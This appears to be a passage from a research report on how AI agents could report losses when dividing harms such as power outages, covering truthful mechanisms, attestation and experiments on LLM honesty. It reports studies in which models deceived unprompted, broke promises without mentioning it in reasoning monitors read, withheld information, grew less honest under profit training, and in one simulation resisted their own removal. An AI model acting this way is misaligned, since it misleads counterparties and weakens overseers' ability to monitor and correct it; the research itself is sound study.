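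The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. Every agent must be able to prove its exact type, which a site often can't do. The devices must bind the agents, even when punishing another agent harms the one that does it. The agents must also start with the same beliefs about each other's types, share a source of random numbers that they all trust, and aim for the same outcome. If agent 1's program is set to claim 60% of the gain and agent 2's is set to accept no less than half, the agents may punish each other instead of making a deal.

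A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would be fragile, because a harmless difference in the code could trigger a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that simulates the others and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, each one cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. A shared random signal makes them all do this at the same time. A cheat can exploit these moments, but its average gain is at most

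u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff available to any agent. If ε is 1%, the limit is about 2% of u.

In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency. One obstacle is that an agent's code may reveal the information the agent is protecting. They suggested placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where the copies could read each other's code but send out only the agreed results. A second obstacle is that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

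### What signatures and attestation prove

An agent also has to show that the code it shared is the code that controls its behaviour. A signed copy isn't enough, because a *digital signature* shows only that someone with a particular secret key signed a record and that nobody has changed the record since.

In *hardware attestation*, a chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded into a protected area and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the chip and its manufacturer can then check which program the chip loaded.

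| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this record | Whether the record is true, and whether the key was stolen |
| Cryptographic commitment | The sender fixed this report before opening it | Whether the report was true to begin with |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded exactly this program | Whether the program's inputs were true |
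| Signed meter reading | A certain meter recorded this figure | Whether the meter was accurate, and what an outage would have cost |

Attestation could keep an operator honest about its calculations. If the agents send encrypted reports directly to an attested program that applies the VCG rule, the operator can't tell B that A reported 19. But the program will process a report from an invented site as if the site were real, so the agents still need a way to check who is taking part.

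Attestation does less to keep the agents honest. An owner can still feed inflated accounts to an attested model. The owner can also run the model several times with different accounts and submit the report it likes best, unless the system records every run. For a neural network, the fingerprint identifies the parameters but doesn't show how the network will behave in a new situation.

### What agent protocols specify

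AI agents widely use two communication standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that more than 150 organisations had adopted A2A as of 2026, and that PayPal uses it in services for merchants.

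A2A specifies the format of messages, the stages a task goes through, and the *Agent Cards* in which agents describe what they can do. Version 1.0 added signed cards to make impersonation harder. Neither standard guarantees that a negotiation will be efficient, that each side will do at least as well as it would without a deal, or that being honest will be in each side's interest.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes adding a layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. The layer could block an offer made out of turn or a payment that doesn't follow from the bids, but not a claim of 40 from a site that would lose only 10, because that claim breaks no rule the layer can check.

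## How AI agents report in experiments

The theorems assume that an agent lies when lying benefits it and reports honestly otherwise. Researchers have begun to test both parts of that assumption on language models, mostly in experiments with auctions, assigning school places and bargaining over groceries.

### Reports under truthful rules

A rule that makes honesty the best choice helps only if the agents then report honestly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two models in a three-bidder VCG auction, with 30 trials each. The bidder with the highest value, 90, should win and pay the second-highest bid. That bidder bid exactly 90 in every trial with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won all 60 trials, so an operator that looked only at outcomes wouldn't have noticed the difference. The errors also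 cost the smaller model nothing, because the price doesn't depend on the winner's own bid.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues compared five models with people in seven kinds of auction. They told each model to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the average gap between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructions from published summary statistics. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids.

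| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, sealed, unrelated values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, sealed, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Clock, open, related values | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – |
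| Clock, closed, related values | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |

In a clock auction, the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. Truthful play is the best strategy, as in a sealed second-price auction, but the agent only has to compare the current price with its value. Clock auctions reduced errors wherever there were enough bids to tell. Describing the sealed auction as a clock, without changing the rule, cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%.

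GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, bid almost exactly its true value in the sealed second-price auctions. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy at the start instead of going through the steps, so there were no bids to measure. The other four models are older or smaller, and their results may be a poor guide to how current models behave.

Errors of 10% wouldn't do much damage in an outage. If every report is within 10% of the true loss, the site with the lowest report loses at most 22% more than the site that should have gone dark (1.1/0.9 = 1.22). With errors as large as Llama 3 8B's, there would be no useful limit on the extra loss.

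School choice is closer to dividing a harm without money, because schools don't sell places. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for five applicants who each ranked five schools, nurseries or employers. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, setting, matching rule and set of preferences, then compared the share of honest rankings with published results for people.

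| Rule | How it works | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest rankings, AI agents | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Applicants choose in an order drawn by lot | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Schools hold applicants provisionally and can drop them for better ones | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | As above, but cancels provisional places that displaced others to no purpose | No | 87% | about 70% |
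| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade the priorities they hold at different schools | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | Schools accept applicants for good at once, first choices first | No | lowest of the five | many misreport |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance come from sets of preferences where a participant could gain by lying under the adjusted version. The human figures for random order and top trading cycles come from experiments with different instructions, so those comparisons are less exact.

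The agents were more honest than people, mostly for the reason the theory gives. They lied most under the Boston rule, where lying often got them a better place. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, many of their lies backfired. Top trading cycles was an exception to the pattern. No lie can help an applicant under that rule, but Gemini was less honest under it than under the adjusted rule, where lying can sometimes help.

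Hoshino and colleagues told every agent the others' full preferences, so profitable lies were as easy to find as possible. This makes the high rates of honesty more impressive. But the agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, though neither was in the prompt. They may have been recalling textbooks, and if so, they could do worse under an unfamiliar rule for dividing outages.

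### Bargaining without a mechanism

Agents that negotiate freely often settle for a split that looks fair. In another task from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divided two goods they valued differently. Giving each agent the good it valued more would have been best, and splitting both goods equally would have achieved 75% of the maximum. When the agents negotiated freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75% of the maximum with one model and 76% with the other.

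Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied honesty directly by having a buyer and a seller haggle over cheap goods such as rice or soap, each with a private limit on the price. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of their offers. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew its own limit and only a range for its opponent's.

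Another language model scored each informed agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading statements that are technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3 as the informed side. A second judge model from a different developer ranked the results in almost the same order but recorded more outright lies.

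The misleading talk didn't give the better-informed side an advantage. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58% to 70% of the gain from trade, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62% to 68%. Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take the larger share.

The offers explain most of this. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. Not knowing that they were asking for too much worked like a commitment to a tough position. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, as if knowing a deal was possible made them readier to settle. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's trials, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's hardly changed.

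These negotiations were easy. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and nearly every pair made a deal. Agents dividing a harm may not know whether any deal would help, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that some good deals must fail in that case. Each model also bargained only with a copy of itself.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible in these negotiations. The reward included nothing about honesty or deception. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the total gain from trade, and training it as a seller moved the price by 35% or 47% of that gain, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. With one method, the trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer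 lost money by trading.

The gains didn't always come from lying. Without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer said. The trained seller kept its advantage without messages but closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. It relied on aggressive offers, and its lower honesty may have been a by-product.

When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it made fewer deals than before training, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the possible gain. The loss of honesty persisted when the goods were more expensive. Nobody has shown that larger models respond to this training in the same way, but an owner who optimises an agent for low outage costs would give it a similar reward.

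### Deception that nobody asked for

*Four Bridges* (2026) lists several recent studies in which agents deceived each other without being told to, in settings from simple games to long simulations. How often this happens depends heavily on what counts as deception.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games where players announce an action and then choose one in private. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their payoff, so the figure doesn't measure how often models break promises they chose to make.

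Agents broke their promises 73% of the time when doing so would benefit the agent without hurting the group, 38% of the time when it would benefit the agent but hurt the group, and 28% of the time when it would hurt the agent but help the group. When most models broke a promise, their reasoning usually contained no mention of it, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful.

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a second study by some of the same researchers, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 agents write their own messages in a settlement that was running out of resources. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The agents deceived in 29% of messages when their goals were fully aligned and in 22% when they competed. Competing agents sent fewer messages and hoarded resources instead. In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which an agent planned to deceive, it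 withheld information and sent no deceptive message. An operator that fines false reports wouldn't catch this, and would have to count silence against an agent, as the payers do when agents can prove their losses.

AI agents can also make false statements by mistake. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents from 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and about 65% of those contained a false factual claim. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in a bank ledger. In 73% of those cases, they had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The main judge found no stated intention to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails with available reasoning,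 although the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning.

An operator that fined every false claim would therefore punish many careless mistakes. Fines might still help if they led owners to make their agents check the records.

Agents that had recently received a misaligned email from a partner had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock raised the odds of sending one by a factor of 1.58, though this effect was weaker and no longer clear when other models classified the emails. If the effect is real, agents may also be more likely to send misaligned messages during grid emergencies, when power is scarce.

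### When preferences depend on the prompt

The experiments on truthful rules gave each agent a fixed value. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that standard truthful auctions such as VCG fail for language models whose valuations depend on their prompts. Guo proposes *obviously strategy-proof* rules instead. Under these rules, at the point where an agent would first depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending clock auction has this property.

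The proof for VCG assumes that an agent's losses don't depend on what it reports. But a prompt can affect an agent in several ways, and only some of them stop the proof from applying.

Suppose site A would lose 10 in an outage and its owner tells the agent to keep the power on at any cost. The agent reports 30, so B loses power and A pays 20 to avoid a loss of 10. The prompt has changed only how the agent pursues the owner's interests, and the owner is 10 worse off than if the agent had reported 10. Under VCG, truthful reporting is still in the owner's interest, because choosing a prompt is an indirect way of choosing a report. No report serves the owner better than 10, so no prompt serves the owner better than one that makes the agent report 10.

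A prompt can also change whose interests count. Suppose site A's owner tells its agent to include the staff's fear, which the owner values at 15. The agent honestly reports 25, so the operator disconnects B, and A pays 20. If the fear counts, this is efficient, because B's loss is only 20. If it doesn't, A's loss is only 10 and the operator has disconnected the wrong site. No payment formula can determine which figure is right, so the operator has to say beforehand which losses sites may include.

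The proof fails if an agent's valuation changes during the process. A's agent might put A's loss at 10 before it reads the payment rule and at 25 afterwards, or lower its figure because B's agent writes that a good neighbour would take the outage. Such an agent has no fixed loss to report, so the operator can't say what an honest report would be. A clock format makes the rule easier to follow, but an agent whose valuation drifts as the price changes still has no fixed point at which to drop out.

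So far, the evidence points mostly to the first kind of effect. In Shah and colleagues' study, describing an auction as a clock changed the bids. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, honest reporting was about four percentage points lower in the job market than in the school and nursery settings. The researchers in both studies had told the agents their values or preferences, so the wording probably changed how the agents pursued them. The effect in the simulated fishing community is closer to the second kind. One added line about self-interest made agents there much less willing to accept their own removal.

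### What a small taste for honesty can do

The standard theory assumes that agents don't care about honesty for its own sake. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (2012), Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen asked what changes if at least one agent cares a little. A *partially honest* agent tells the truth unless a lie would get it a better outcome.

Partial honesty helps to remove dishonest equilibria when the agents know one another's losses but the operator doesn't. Suppose each of the three agents reports the losses of all three sites, and the operator acts on any report that at least two agents make. All three claim that A would lose 30, B 20 and C 40, so B gets the outage. No agent can change this alone, so the lie is an equilibrium. But if C's agent is partially honest, it switches to the true figures, because switching alone doesn't change the outcome. B's agent can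 then move the outage to A by making the same report as C's, so the lie is no longer an equilibrium.

Dutta and Sen proved that with three or more agents, one partially honest agent is enough to implement any rule that satisfies *no veto power*, even if the operator doesn't know which agent it is. A rule satisfies this condition if it allows any outcome that is the favourite of all agents but one. Without payments, disconnecting the site with the smallest loss breaks the condition, because A and B are both fully satisfied with disconnecting C, even when C's loss isn't the smallest. With payments, each agent wants the most money for itself, so no two agents share a favourite and the condition holds automatically.

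Navin Kartik, Olivier Tercieux and Richard Holden (2014), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, showed that two agents are enough if the operator can punish one without affecting the other. Suppose A would lose 20 and B would lose 10, and both agents know it. B's report decides who goes dark. A's report only checks B's, and B pays a fine of 50 if they differ. A's agent can't affect its own outcome, so even a tiny preference for honesty makes it tell the truth. B's agent expects this, so it tells the truth too. But a tiny bribe or a little spite could outweigh such a small preference.

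A small taste for honesty achieves less when only the agent itself knows its loss. Suppose an operator must give an outage to one of two sites and there are no payments. Each site would lose 10 or 40, with equal probability and independently of the other. If the agents have no taste for honesty, the operator can do no better than a lottery, which gives an average loss of 25. Now suppose telling the truth is worth 1 to each agent. When the reports differ, the operator can give the outage to the site reporting 10 with a probability of 60% instead of 50%. A site with a loss of 10 could lower its chance of an outage by 10 percentage points by lying. This would reduce its expected loss by 1, which is no more than telling the truth is worth to it, so it stays honest.

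| What honesty is worth to each agent | Largest chance for the lower report | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 23.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 17.5 |

The last figure is what an operator with full knowledge would achieve. Reaching it requires agents to value honesty at half of what a low-loss site would lose in an outage. A self-interested firm is unlikely to value honesty that much, but developers can try to train an AI agent to do so.

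### Developers' rules and the price of honesty

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and it counts technically true statements that create a false impression as deception. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests, and it may decline to reveal information. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, includes honesty and transparency among its five values but treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. An operator can't tell from that ordering whether a model would bluff a rival site if the model's owner wanted it to.

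Written rules don't guarantee truthful reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score of the five models in the grocery negotiations, at 1.1, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. The model may have treated the haggling as a game in which both sides expect bluffing, but an operator would still have to plan for misleading statements.

An agent that never deceives could still stay silent about a generator, so honesty rules help most when the operator asks every site a direct question and counts a refusal to answer against that site.

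Owners will choose honest agents only if honesty doesn't cost them too much. Under VCG it costs nothing, while under the naive rule a lone honest agent is certain to bear the outage. The negotiation experiments fall somewhere in between:

- The grocery negotiations can't show whether honest models earn less than dishonest ones. Each model faced itself, so its average share was close to half however much it bluffed.
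- In *Evolving Deception* (2026), strong non-reasoning models won 66% of bidding contests when told that deception was allowed and 80% when the instructions didn't mention it. They deceived in both versions, but less in the second.
- In the vending-machine businesses, a model's performance didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails.
- The profit-trained seller is the clearest case of a less honest agent taking money from an untrained one, though its aggressive offers did most of the work.

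Untrained models seem to deceive more than benefits them. Training them for profit could make their deception more effective, which would give owners a stronger reason to avoid honest agents.

### From prices and school places to harm

The results on strategy-proof rules should carry over best. Letting agents choose in a random order works the same way whether they pick schools or outage times, and the agents were almost perfectly honest under this rule. An operator that pays agents to accept an outage can run a clock auction with a falling price instead of a rising one. But the job-market wording had a small effect on reports, so a prompt about patients or spoiled medicine might change them too, and nobody knows in which direction.

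Real losses are also harder to report than the values in these experiments, where the researchers gave each agent an exact number or ranking. A site's agent would have to estimate its loss from invoices, sensors and guesses, and a care home's agent would also have to put a number on people's fear. Agents misstated even facts that they could look up in the vending-machine emails.

Some of the experiments did involve burdens. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one of the six games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, someone has to accept a loss or everyone suffers a larger one. But the players know all the payoffs, so no agent has a private loss to misstate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* came closer to testing how agents report private losses. It asked three agents to divide five tasks, and each agent alone knew how burdensome the tasks were for it. They agreed in only one of 24 attempts, and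 that division achieved 52% of the possible efficiency. We can infer little about honesty from the failures, because the set-up was partly faulty and all three agents had to accept an identical assignment within six rounds.

None of these experiments asked agents to report private losses under a rule that then imposed a harm on one of them. It is therefore unknown how many current models would report 100 under the naive rule, or whether those models would stop once the operator switched to VCG.
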